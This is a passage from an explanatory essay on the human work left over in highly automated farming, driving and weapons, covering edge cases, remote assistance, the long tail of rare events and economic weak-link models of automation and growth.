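# Humans and edge cases in highly automated production and warfare

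## What full automation, edge cases and human leverage mean

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Factories, farms, vehicle fleets and armed forces have automated much of their work, but in most of them a few people still handle whatever the machines cannot. A driverless tractor is a small-scale example of this arrangement. Debate about the people who do this remaining work tends to conflate three questions: whether the work will last, whether they can do it well, and whether it gives them any leverage over the machines' owners.

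The American manufacturer John Deere sells tractors that till a field with nobody in the cab. On the 8R model, six pairs of cameras cover every direction, and onboard software sorts each image's pixels into classes such as ground, sky or tree in about a tenth of a second. If something unfamiliar stands in the way, the tractor stops. Miller (2023) reports in *Deere Uses Images for Autonomous Tech* that people at SparkAI, a New York firm that Deere bought, then look at the images and decide whether the tractor may go on. If they see only a shadow, they restart it, and the farmer reads about the stop in a report at the end of the job. If they see a real obstacle, they pass the decision to the farmer. According to Vision Systems Design's *John Deere Introduces Autonomous Tractor*, several reviewers judge the images independently and restart the tractor only if all agree, which takes about 23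 seconds.

For a time, John Deere's autonomous tractor kept stopping for birds. Its engineers had not expected so many, so they created an image class called "floaters" and set the software to keep driving, since birds fly away. AgriNews' *John Deere brings autonomous tillage operation to farmers* (2025) reported that a farmer could start a newer model in the evening, sleep while it tilled, and direct it around an obstacle by phone.

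The birds were an edge case, meaning a rare situation that the designers of an automated system did not prepare it to handle reliably. Engineers also use the term for events that are familiar to farmers. Truck & Off-Highway Engineering (2022), for example, applied it to flocks of birds and to swarms of insects at night. "Rare" therefore seems to mean rare in the data and plans that the designers worked from. An exception is any event in which an automated system stops, fails or asks for a person, and edge cases are only one cause. Deere's tractor also alerts the farmer to mechanical trouble, and a worn part is a foreseeable exception. Better image recognition will prevent exceptions caused by birds but not those caused by worn parts.

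The SparkAI reviewers provide remote assistance, which means that they advise or instruct, from a distance, a machine that otherwise runs itself. This is a residual human role, work that people still do after most of a process has been automated. Full automation would leave no such role, because the process would run, repair itself and recover from exceptions without human labour. Deere's driverless tractor fell short of this at launch because farmers still had to come back every eight hours to refuel it and move it between fields, according to Slashdot's *John Deere's Self-Driving Tractor Lets Farmers Leave the Cab*. Self-sufficient AI would extend full automation to a whole economy. It is a still hypothetical set of AI systems, machines and supply chains that could maintain and expand itself without human labour.

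A weak link, or bottleneck task, limits total output no matter how much other work gets done. Leverage is the ability to win concessions by withholding something that others need and cannot easily replace. Someone who does a weak-link task may have leverage, but only if they are hard to replace.

### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and soldiers often describe a person's place in an automated system in relation to "the loop", the cycle in which the system senses, decides and acts. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) traces the phrase to a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. A middle category came later, and Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) set out the three-way division now standard for weapons.

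With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. The stopped tractor works this way, since it stays put until somebody clears it. So did American defences against small drones in 2021, when an officer of the responsible Pentagon office told reporters that the military had no authority to take the human out of the loop. (That rule covered one kind of engagement. US policy on autonomous weapons in general contains no such requirement, as Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, points out.)

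With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. One operator can supervise up to eight driverless orchard sprayers made by GUSS, which Deere bought (*John Deere acquires spray developer/marketer Guss Automation*, 2025). Many armed forces protect bases and vehicles with supervised weapons that fire on incoming munitions automatically, because a person would not have time to approve each shot.

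A person who is out of the loop plays no part while the system acts. In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) gave the industrial example of a pressurised water reactor, where some failures unfold within seconds, too fast for any operator to help. She argued that the plant needs a reliable automatic response, however much it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot supply one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A military example is the AMRAAM, a radar-guided missile that fighter pilots fire at other aircraft. After launch, it flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the target and works out its own path to it.

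The same missile shows how ambiguous the labels are. *Principles into Practice*, a work on military ethics, notes that the human is in the loop if the loop means the decision to launch, and out of it if the loop means the guidance to the target. DiNapoli finds the same problem in adaptive cruise control, where the driver is in the loop of driving the car and on the loop of keeping its speed and distance. The labels are useful only when a writer names the decision in question, and even then they do not measure how much control the human has. Human Rights Watch, for example, counts a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that it makes no difference.

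### Jidoka

Machines that stop and call for help, like the tractor, have a long history. In 1896 Sakichi Toyoda, whose family later founded Toyota, developed a power loom that stopped when the crosswise thread broke. The company traces its principle of jidoka, which it translates loosely as "automation with a human touch", to his looms. When a machine detects a fault, it stops, a display board called an andon lights up, and a worker comes to deal with the problem. Workers can also stop the line by pulling a cord.

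Under jidoka, people handle exceptions and do not have to watch machines that are running well. Jidoka also reduces exceptions, because workers are supposed to find the cause of each stop and prevent it from recurring, much as Deere's engineers did with the birds. Toyota believes that machines cannot evolve on their own and that only humans can carry out kaizen, or continuous improvement, but a machine able to redesign its own process would disprove this.

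The design works only when stopping is safe and cheap. A loom can sit idle until a weaver arrives, but an aircraft cannot stop in flight, and some chemical processes are costly or dangerous to halt.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote about process plants and flight decks, where operators had to take over in abnormal conditions. She argued that a designer who considers the operator unreliable tries to eliminate him by automating whatever the designer can specify. The operator is left with "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate", an arbitrary collection that nobody planned as a job. These tasks are mainly monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

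Taking over from a machine requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. After months of watching a machine do the work, an experienced operator may have become inexperienced. Knowledge of the process also fades, since people recall best what they use often and learn a process by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

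The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. Manual operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an operator called by an alarm has no time to do this. The alarm also means that something is already wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having less.

People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for much more than half an hour on a display where little happened. An automatic alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody must notice when the alarm fails. More fundamentally, if the owners installed a computer because it makes decisions faster and better than the operator, the operator cannot check those decisions in real time.

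She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may require the most training. Simulators help, but they cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so she recommended teaching general problem-solving strategies.

Bainbridge's argument rests on what psychologists knew about skill and attention, and its central prediction can be tested experimentally. It applies most strongly where failures are rare and fast and stopping the process has serious consequences. It applies much less to Deere's reviewers. The tractor stands still while they think, and because they handle stops from many machines, they may routinely see events that any one farmer rarely sees. Bainbridge allowed for this, noting that frequent alarms give an operator plenty of practice.

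### Why a task stays human

Some tasks stay with people because machines cannot do them. This reason no longer applies once engineers find a way to specify the task or to train a machine on enough examples, as they did with the birds. Engineers may solve one situation but not the next, so solving many edge cases does not prove that few remain.

Other tasks stay human because people are cheaper. Bainbridge noted that the value of a product may not justify automating every mode of operation. The technology for these tasks may already exist, and the reason for using people ends when machines get cheaper, wages rise or workers become scarce. Deere's retrofit kits fit many existing tractors and tillage tools, so farmers don't have to buy new ones. Iowa Agribusiness Radio Network's *Farmers see stronger results from Deere autonomous tillage* (2025) called 2025 the first season in which many farmers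 saw the system work at scale, and linked their interest to tight labour and short spells of suitable weather.

A rule or a customer may also require a person. California's workplace safety code requires somebody to be at the controls of any self-propelled machine while it moves, so a farmer there may need a driver for a tractor that could work unattended in the Midwest. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that the state's safety board had rejected petitions filed in 2019 and 2021 to relax the rule, and that no formal rulemaking had begun by the end of August 2026. A growers' representative on the state's advisory committee said that labour unions wanted safety data from California farms, which nobody could lawfully collect under the existing rule.

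Such a requirement ends when lawmakers amend it, when officials reinterpret it or when customers come to trust the machine. Reinterpretation can happen quietly, as when one county official reads the Californian code as not covering a field with no employees in it, though the state agency has not confirmed this.

A single task can have more than one of these protections. Removing one then changes nothing until the others go too.

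### Persistence, performance and leverage

The claim that residual roles persist is the weakest of the three. It can be true even if few jobs remain, as when a crew shrinks to one person supervising eight sprayers.

People may have a role and still be unable to perform it. Bainbridge's monitor has a secure position but an impossible task. An officer who supervises a weapon too fast to follow is in much the same situation, because the officer can press a button but has no basis for deciding when to press it. A staff list would show that both are employed, but only tests and accident records can show whether they make a difference.

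People can also perform a role well and have no leverage. The early tractor reviewers were third-party contractors in what was effectively a call centre, according to the account that Slashdot quoted. Even if they did the job perfectly, Deere could respond to a strike by hiring other contractors or sending every stop straight to the farmer, who would lose time but could still till the field. Their work is useful, but they look easy to replace. To have leverage, they would need to be scarce, act together and control something whose loss would hurt Deere before it could find a substitute.

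The stakes are higher in warfare than in production. Human Rights Watch warned that dictators who fear their troops might turn on them could use robots instead. Robotic forces may still need technicians, perhaps highly skilled ones, but whether those technicians could restrain a ruler by refusing to work depends on how many others could do the job and how long the machines would run without that work.

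Workers can have leverage even without competence. If the law requires an operator at the controls, he can halt the machine by staying home, even if he would be of little use in an emergency. He keeps this power only as long as the machine's owners cannot get the law changed.

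## Why rare situations are hard to automate away

Deere's engineers dealt with the birds by adding one class to the tractor's software. Open settings such as fields and roads may have far too many edge cases for engineers to keep doing this until the tractor never needs a person, as they could if only a few hundred remained. A few kinds of situation make up most of what a machine encounters. The rest form a long tail, a vast number of kinds that each occur very rarely but can together be common.

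In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, compares severe crashes to large lottery prizes. Someone who recorded the results of a million Powerball tickets would probably see no prize of $1 million or more, and might conclude that no such prizes exist. Severe crashes matter most, but they are missing from driving data because they are similarly rare.

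A situation can also be new because it combines familiar things in an unfamiliar way. A driver at a stop sign on a fixed post stops and then goes, even if a pedestrian is resting a hand on the post. If a construction worker is holding the sign, the driver has to wait until the worker turns it round. The number of possible combinations grows quickly. The essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* supposes a self-driving car with 100 subsystems, any six of which might interact to cause a problem. That allows about 1.2 billion sets of six. Most will never cause trouble, but testers cannot try them all to find out which will.

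### How often something new turns up

It is possible to estimate how often a machine will meet a kind of event that nobody has recorded before. The method came out of Alan Turing and I. J. Good's attempts to break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, as *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) recounts. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

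where f₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and n is the number of observations. The reasoning is simple. Pick any past observation at random. If its kind appears only once in the record, it would have been new had it come last. The chance of picking such an observation is f₁/n, and the next observation should resemble the earlier ones.

Suppose a company has logged 1,000,000 machine-hours, counts each hour as one observation, and finds 500 kinds of event that occurred exactly once. The estimated rate of new kinds is then 500/1,000,000, or one per 2,000 machine-hours. A fleet of 10,000 running machines logs 10,000 machine-hours every hour, so it would produce about five new kinds of event an hour. If each takes a person six minutes to deal with, together they take up half of one person's time. Repeats of known problems and ordinary breakdowns would add to this. Still, a long tail of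 rare events can guarantee that some human work remains while providing very few jobs.

The estimate depends on how finely the company sorts events into kinds. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) adapts Good-Turing to machine learning and tests it on data from wearable motion sensors. One dataset contained 14 activities. Splitting these by the tilt of the sensor produced 44 distinct states, and splitting them further by intensity of movement produced 78. Each split left more of the data in states with few examples. With even finer categories, about 95% of cases fell into states with fewer than five examples. The researchers got the same figure from 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis code and took this as a sign that the method works generally. The match may only show that splitting a small sample into many categories leaves few examples in each. For staffing, the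 useful categories are those that call for different responses, and a new kind of event matters only if the machine cannot handle it.

### Koopman's heavy tail

A worked example in Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018) shows why the shape of the tail matters. A car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles, and its makers test it for a billion miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles, the testers see each kind about ten times and, with luck, fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles, the testers see only 1% of them, and fixing those raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

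The testers would record about 1,000 surprises in both cases, so they could tell the cases apart only by the number of one-offs. With 100 kinds of surprise, there would be almost no one-offs. With 100,000 kinds, nearly all the surprises would be one-offs, and Good-Turing would correctly predict a new kind about every million miles.

Koopman has not shown that real roads resemble the second case. In a 2018 slide, he put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution". He is more confident in his later essay, where he argues that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars learning that there are too many edge cases to catch. He thinks catching enough of them to live with the remaining risk is "easily a decade away", if it is possible at all. But he defines an edge case so broadly that every mistake by a self-driving car counts as one, unless an equipment defect caused it. On that definition,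 continuing mistakes are not evidence of a heavy tail. A company's record of one-offs would be better evidence, especially if it showed whether they became less frequent as miles accumulated.

### Average and peak demand

The half-person in the example is an average, and it isn't a good guide to staffing because machines often get into trouble together. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) point out in *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that a flood or blizzard affects every vehicle in the area, and that Halloween fills the streets with strange-looking pedestrians on one evening. A clock change or a coordinated cyberattack could affect a whole fleet.

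If a fifth of the 10,000 machines call at once, handling the 2,000 calls at six minutes each would take 200 person-hours. One person working without a break would need more than eight days to clear the queue. Clearing it within an hour would take 200 people, 400 times the average requirement. Something like this happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut stalled hundreds of Waymo's robotaxis, according to *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*.

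Koopman urges companies to plan for such surges. They can pay people to stand by, train other staff to help, or design machines that can safely wait. Waiting does little harm in a field but a great deal at a busy junction. Where machines cannot wait, the owner needs enough people for the worst hour, and most of them will have little to do the rest of the time.

### Proving that failures are rare

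Owners may keep people helping a machine that no longer needs them, because they first have to show that it can work without help. If the machine's true failure rate per trial is p, the chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a p of roughly 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After n trials without a failure, the owner can therefore be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, a million machine-hours without a serious failure are compatible with a rate of three per million hours. At that rate, 10,000 machines running day and night would have more than 260 serious failures a year.

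The best-known calculation of this type is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for RAND, an American research organisation. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a company would have to drive its driverless cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no more deadly. This would take 12.5 years with a fleet of 100 cars travelling at 25 miles per hour around the clock, and Google's test fleet had only 55 vehicles at the time. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same 100 cars.

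Those durations apply to small test fleets. By the same arithmetic, 10,000 cars could cover 275 million miles in 46 days. But Koopman, Kane and Black argue that testers who rely on mileage alone should reset the count after every fix, because a fix can introduce a new fault. A company that keeps fixing edge cases would therefore keep losing the miles it had counted as evidence of safety.

The required reliability also varies by product. Russell Ong, who works for a company that labels edge-case data, told Tech Brew (2026) that carmakers had hoped 99.9% would be enough but learned they needed closer to 99.997%. If these are success rates per trial, demonstrating the first takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and demonstrating the second takes about 100,000.

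Testers can find rare failures more efficiently by targeting dangerous conditions than by running random trials. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* gives the example of one vehicle following another. Most random tests reveal little because nothing dramatic happens at most distances and speeds. Testers could instead concentrate on conditions close to a collision, then adjust for how often those conditions arise in normal driving. This works when they know roughly which conditions are dangerous. Koopman objects that test tracks and simulation cover only situations somebody has thought of.

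### Polanyi's paradox

The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell. Economists call this Polanyi's paradox and use it to explain why some tasks that people find easy are hard to automate, since programmers cannot write down rules that nobody can state.

Driving has many unwritten rules. In *Bounded Autonomy*, a chapter on military AI, Schraagen describes what he does when a cyclist approaches from the left. He waits, even though he has the right of way, if the cyclist is going fast and avoids eye contact, but he may go if the cyclist slows down and looks at him. Even this account is too simple, because other road users can change what these signals mean. Some customs also contradict the written rules. In the "Pittsburgh left", a driver turns left as soon as the light goes green, ahead of oncoming traffic, if the oncoming driver cooperates.

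Machine learning gets around part of the paradox because software can learn a task from examples, even if nobody has written rules for it. This helps most with common tasks, which have plenty of examples. For a rare event, there may be neither a rule to program nor enough examples to learn from.

### Ways around the tail

When one machine in a fleet makes a mistake, the whole fleet can be corrected, which is an advantage over human workers. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes how the self-driving technology company uses generative AI to turn rare failures into targeted training. The 10,000 machines in the example collect another million machine-hours every 100 hours, so they would soon get through a list of 100 surprises, but a list of 100,000 would take them much longer.

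Retraining can also fail. Koopman cites a school district that tried, without success, to help Waymo teach its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects that end-to-end learning can make unwanted behavior hard to remove, though he calls this speculation. In end-to-end learning, a system learns to drive directly from examples instead of separately programmed steps. Tech Brew noted that school buses are fairly common, so this failure is stronger evidence about training methods than about the number of rare situations.

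A machine might also reason its way through a situation it has never seen. AI models got much better at this in 2026. ARC-AGI-3 tests it with games in which an AI agent sees a grid of coloured cells and a choice of actions, but isn't told the rules or the goal. A score of 100% means completing every level at least as efficiently as people playing for the first time. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score for a frontier model rose from 0.51% in March to 7.78% in July. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

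Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, the software around a model that manages things like its memory. In December, Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% with a special harness.

These results undermine the assumption that AI always fails in unfamiliar situations. They are weaker evidence about physical work, because the games wait while the model thinks and a wrong move hurts nobody. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the model impressive but said the key unknown was how robustly it could model new environments. He expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

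Tests on rare driving scenes address the problem more directly. For *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 scenes with features such as accidents, road closures and bad weather. They scored each planned path from 0 for a crash to 10 for driving like an expert. A reasonable path that ignores the driving instruction, such as going straight instead of turning right, scores 4. The best model that reasons in words before acting averaged 5.06, against 3.52 for the best of three that do not.

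The reasoning models also planned paths that differed from the actions in their written reasoning in 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model. For eight of the ten models, a simple program that carried out the written actions produced better paths. These models had often worked out what to do and then failed to do it, which looks like a problem engineers can fix. The best planner's paths, however, were better than its reasoning. The test did not simulate how other traffic would react, and it included lighter general-purpose models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the strongest ones. *nuReasoning* (2026), which introduces another dataset of rare driving scenes, likewise describes current driving models as brittle in such scenes and attributes this partly to a shortage of suitable training data.

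Better reasoning would reduce the share of new situations that need a person, but not how many occur. If a model could handle nine out of ten, the fleet of 10,000 would need help with a new kind of event once every two hours instead of five times an hour. The model would also have to recognise that it could not handle the tenth. Koopman warns that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar conditions, and a car that misreads a situation and drives on does not call for help. A fall in calls could therefore mean that the machines have improved or that they are missing more of their own mistakes.

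Engineers can also simplify the surroundings. Fencing off a robot removes passers-by, and standard containers remove odd shapes. If a simpler design cut the interacting subsystems in the earlier example from 100 to 20, the number of possible sets of six would fall from 1.2 billion to fewer than 39,000. Robotaxi companies partly simplified their surroundings by testing mostly in sunny parts of California and Arizona, as Schraagen notes. The benefit may not carry over to a new location or season, which brings different edge cases. Fencing also doesn't prevent power cuts or stop parts from wearing out.

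Finally, some systems can avoid the problem by stopping or discarding the item. A factory that makes cheap plastic parts can throw away any that its cameras cannot classify, because each is worth less than six minutes of an inspector's time. The exception still occurs, but nobody has to resolve it. This is probably the most complete answer to the long tail in production, though it works only where the machine notices that something is wrong and the waste or delay is acceptable.

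### Exceptions that an enemy creates

The Good-Turing estimate and the 3/n bound assume that future cases will resemble past ones, so neither applies when an opponent chooses the next case. An enemy in war, unlike a flood or a pedestrian, looks for the situation that a machine handles worst and can repeat it once he finds it. An event that never occurred in a million hours of testing could then occur in every engagement.

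Koopman's 2018 slides include an experiment in which a neural network stopped recognising a picture of a bus after researchers altered it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Armies have cruder methods of disrupting automated systems, including decoys, camouflage and the radio jamming that both sides use in Ukraine.

Schraagen cites Lindsay, a fellow contributor to his book, who argues that AI relies on large amounts of data and stable judgments, both hard to come by in war. Schraagen infers that drones tested in peacetime will not be robust enough for combat. His wider suggestion that AI-enabled killer robots may never materialise is less convincing. He bases it partly on the troubles of self-driving cars up to 2023, and he also mentions reports that Ukraine was already using drones that could identify and attack military objects independently.

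Stopping is also much less safe in war than on a farm. A vehicle that stops under fire is an easy target. Some weapons can abandon an attack and crash in an empty place, which protects bystanders but loses the weapon and leaves the target intact.

On the other hand, armed forces can sometimes tolerate failures that a robotaxi company could not. Cheap attack drones may be worth launching even if half of them miss. Some military tasks are also narrow enough to automate with simple rules. Phalanx and Goalkeeper, ship-defence guns developed in the 1970s, use no AI and engage incoming objects whose speed and angle of approach fall within limits that operators set. They would destroy a friendly target that fitted those limits, a risk navies accept in a last line of defence.

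An adversary will therefore keep creating new exceptions, but people may not always be the ones who deal with them. A general model that can work out the rules of an unfamiliar game might eventually adapt to a new decoy faster than a human crew. The adversary would then look for situations that the model handles badly.

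## Economic models in which the last human tasks limit output

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), Luis Garicano modelled how a firm should divide knowledge among its workers. Because learning is costly, not everyone should learn to solve every problem. Workers at the bottom learn to solve the common problems and pass the exceptions up to an expert, who may pass the hardest ones further up. The few people with the rarest knowledge spend their time only on problems that nobody below them could solve.

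This arrangement determines how many workers one expert can serve. Suppose each worker meets one problem per period and can solve a fraction F of them, while the expert spends a fraction h of a period on each unsolved problem. Then n workers pass up n(1 − F) problems, which take hn(1 − F) of the expert's time. The expert is fully occupied when this equals 1, so

n = 1 / (h(1 − F))

If F is 0.99 and h is 0.1, one expert serves 1,000 workers. The same formula applies if machines replace the workers. In the fleet of 10,000 machines that needed half a person, h was 0.1 hours and F was 0.9995, so one person could have served 20,000 machines.

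Raising F from 0.99 to 0.999 lets each expert serve 10,000 machines instead of 1,000. The owner can then dismiss nine experts in ten, or keep them all and run ten times as many machines. The number of experts still limits how many machines the owner can run, unless the machines can skip or discard the hard problems.

In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs add AI agents to a hierarchy like Garicano's. In their model, the work left to people depends on how much the agents know. Agents that know only as much as routine workers push people into problem-solving, while agents that know as much as the experts take over the exceptions and push people into routine work. Firms still employ people for routine work in that case because the compute needed to run AI agents costs money.

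Ide and Talamàs also find that AI that can work alone raises output more than AI that can only advise, but its benefits go mainly to the most knowledgeable people. Advisory AI mainly helps the least knowledgeable, because it solves problems they would otherwise have to pass to someone more knowledgeable. A person's place in the hierarchy therefore depends on what the AI knows and costs, and people who are good at exceptions today may not be the ones handling them later.

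### The arithmetic of weak links

In Garicano's formula, machines and experts work in fixed proportions, so an extra expert with no calls to answer adds nothing. Most production is more flexible. Economists often describe it with a constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function:

Y = (Σ aᵢYᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, Yᵢ is the output of task i, and the weights aᵢ add up to 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential, and unlimited output of some tasks still leaves total output finite. Michael Kremer made a similar point about weak links in his 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

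The function is easiest to work through when σ = 0.5, because it simplifies to 1/Y = Σ aᵢ/Yᵢ. The same formula gives the average speed of a journey made in stages. A traveller who covers nine-tenths of the distance instantly still has to cover the last tenth at the old speed, so the trip is only ten times faster.

Suppose people start out doing every task, with an output of 1 in each, and total output is also 1. Machines then take over all but a share s of the tasks and produce unlimited amounts, so the machine tasks drop out of the sum. If the people doing the remaining tasks carry on as before, total output rises to 1/s. If everyone whose task was automated joins them, each remaining task gets 1/s times as much labour, and total output rises to its cap of 1/s². The cap is 100 times the starting level if people keep a tenth of the tasks, and 10,000 times if they keep a hundredth.

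In a competitive market, the labour share of income also tends to 1, since nobody pays for something available in unlimited amounts. But the share gets close to 1 only when machine output is extremely abundant, as the following figures for s = 0.1 show.

| Output of each machine task (start = 1) | Total output (start = 1) | Labour share | Pay per worker (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
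| 100 | 53 | 53% | 28 |
| 1,000 | 92 | 92% | 84 |
| Unlimited | 100 | 100% | 100 |

In the top row, output has risen tenfold but workers are no better off. They gain when machines become so productive that human work is the scarce input. A society could stay near the top of this table for a long time.

The cap is also very sensitive to the elasticity, σ. The general formula for the cap is (1/s)^(1/(1−σ)). With s = 0.1, the cap is about 18 when σ is 0.2, 27 when σ is 0.3, and 10,000 when σ is 0.75. There is no cap when σ is 1.

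The calculation assumes that displaced workers can do the remaining tasks and that adding workers to those tasks would be useful. This is plausible for nursing or teaching, but much less so for rescuing stuck machines, where a thousand extra people would mostly wait for calls.

### Jones and Tonetti's estimates

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti try to measure how strongly weak links have held back the American economy. In their model, people and machines are substitutes within a task, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. The tasks are complements, with a baseline elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.3. This matches the mean elasticity suggested by a review of other research on how easily capital replaces labour.

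They also point to computers' share of business income, which fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though a chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms should have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

To measure the pace of automation, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list tasks that had been essential to each industry since at least 1950 and that people could in principle do. The tool then estimated how far firms had automated each task in different years. By this measure, machines did 33% of tasks in the private business sector in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

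As machines take over tasks, labour concentrates on the tasks that are left, as in the example with s. With σ at 0.3, this concentration would have raised labour productivity by about 2.4% a year (1.7/0.7). The measured rise was 2.3%, which leaves roughly nothing for people getting better at their tasks and all other sources of growth combined. Jones and Tonetti conclude that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

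In the model, if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken on no new tasks, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity (output growth that more labour and capital cannot explain) would have disappeared. Machines would have become much better at a fixed set of tasks, but the remaining tasks would have limited output.

The 87% depends heavily on its inputs. It falls to 57% if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134% if σ is 0.5, the baseline in Jones and Tonetti's slides from January 2026. At 134%, productivity would have fallen. The automation rate matters even more. If the true rate was half ChatGPT's estimate, the machines' advantage over people shrinks from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

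In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti called this use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, but repetition would not reveal an error that ChatGPT makes every time. The measure may also miss the work that matters most for edge cases. For example, their instructions to ChatGPT classed car painting as fully automated, although a person presumably still deals with blocked nozzles.

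The simulations of the future use the same machinery and add feedback, since automation also speeds up the research that leads to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth rises only to 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been at a constant growth rate. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. (Infinite income is a property of the equations. In practice, something else would run short.)

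Jones and Tonetti run each simulation three ways: machines eventually do every task, people keep 3% of tasks forever, or the human share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. Under the historical pattern, the three paths are indistinguishable for about 75 years. After that, full automation produces explosive growth. If people keep 3% of tasks, growth falls towards 0.5% a year, the rate at which they are assumed to improve. So even decades of good economic data might not be enough to tell whether the last few tasks will ever be automated.

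These estimates have changed with each revision. The 2060 gain was 19% in January and 13% in March. In the May slides that accompany Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, it is 15%, and growth in the fast simulation reaches 13% by 2040. Another version of the paper also appeared in May. Φ, which measures the strength of the feedback, matters more than any of these figures. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1. For the historical pattern, Jones and Tonetti put Φ at 1.40 in January and 0.95 in March, which changed the long-run result from an explosion to very high but steady growth. The slow start remained through the revisions, so it is more trustworthy than the long-run result.

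Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), by the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay, reports that in a simpler calculation, replacing all cognitive labour would raise GDP by only 19%, even if that labour made up half of all inputs. This matches the formula with σ = 0.2; with σ = 0.5, output would double. The calculation leaves out anything the displaced workers might go on to do, so its estimate is more like a lower bound.

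### Why partial automation can raise pay

Weak links also exist inside a single job. In *O-Ring Automation* (2026), Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks whose qualities multiply, so doing one task badly lowers the value of the others. When a machine takes over a task, the worker can spend more time on the rest and do them better.

This effect can be strong even when a machine is no better than the worker at the task it takes over. Suppose a job has three tasks, the quality of each equals the fraction of the day the worker spends on it, and output is the product of the three qualities. A worker who divides the day equally produces ⅓ × ⅓ × ⅓, or 1/27. If a machine then does one task exactly as well as the worker did, the worker can spend half the day on each of the other two. Output rises to ⅓ × ½ × ½, or 1/12, which is 2.25 times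 as much.

The machine quality needed to raise output increases with each task automated. Leaving aside wages and the price of machines, automating the first task raises output if the machine's quality is above about 0.15, and automating the second requires a quality above 0.25. Automating the last task requires a quality above 1, three times what the worker achieved at the start, because the worker now spends the whole day on that task.

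Gans and Goldfarb find that partial automation can raise labour income because it increases the value of the remaining bottleneck tasks. They also find that firms may need to automate several tasks at once, even if the machines improve smoothly. A job could therefore look secure for years and then change abruptly. They argue that widely used indices of exposure to AI, which add up the risk to each task separately, overstate how many workers will lose their jobs.

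Jones gives radiologists as an example. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that medical schools should stop training them, yet there are now more of them and they earn more. Radiologists do much besides reading scans. Jones expects wages to fall in jobs where AI can do every task, such as driving for Uber.

The rise in pay has a limit. Once an owner can credibly threaten to automate the whole job, the worker is unlikely to earn much more than the machines would cost, even if the owner never buys them. Before that point, the worker's share of the extra output depends on bargaining power.

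### Almost everything and everything

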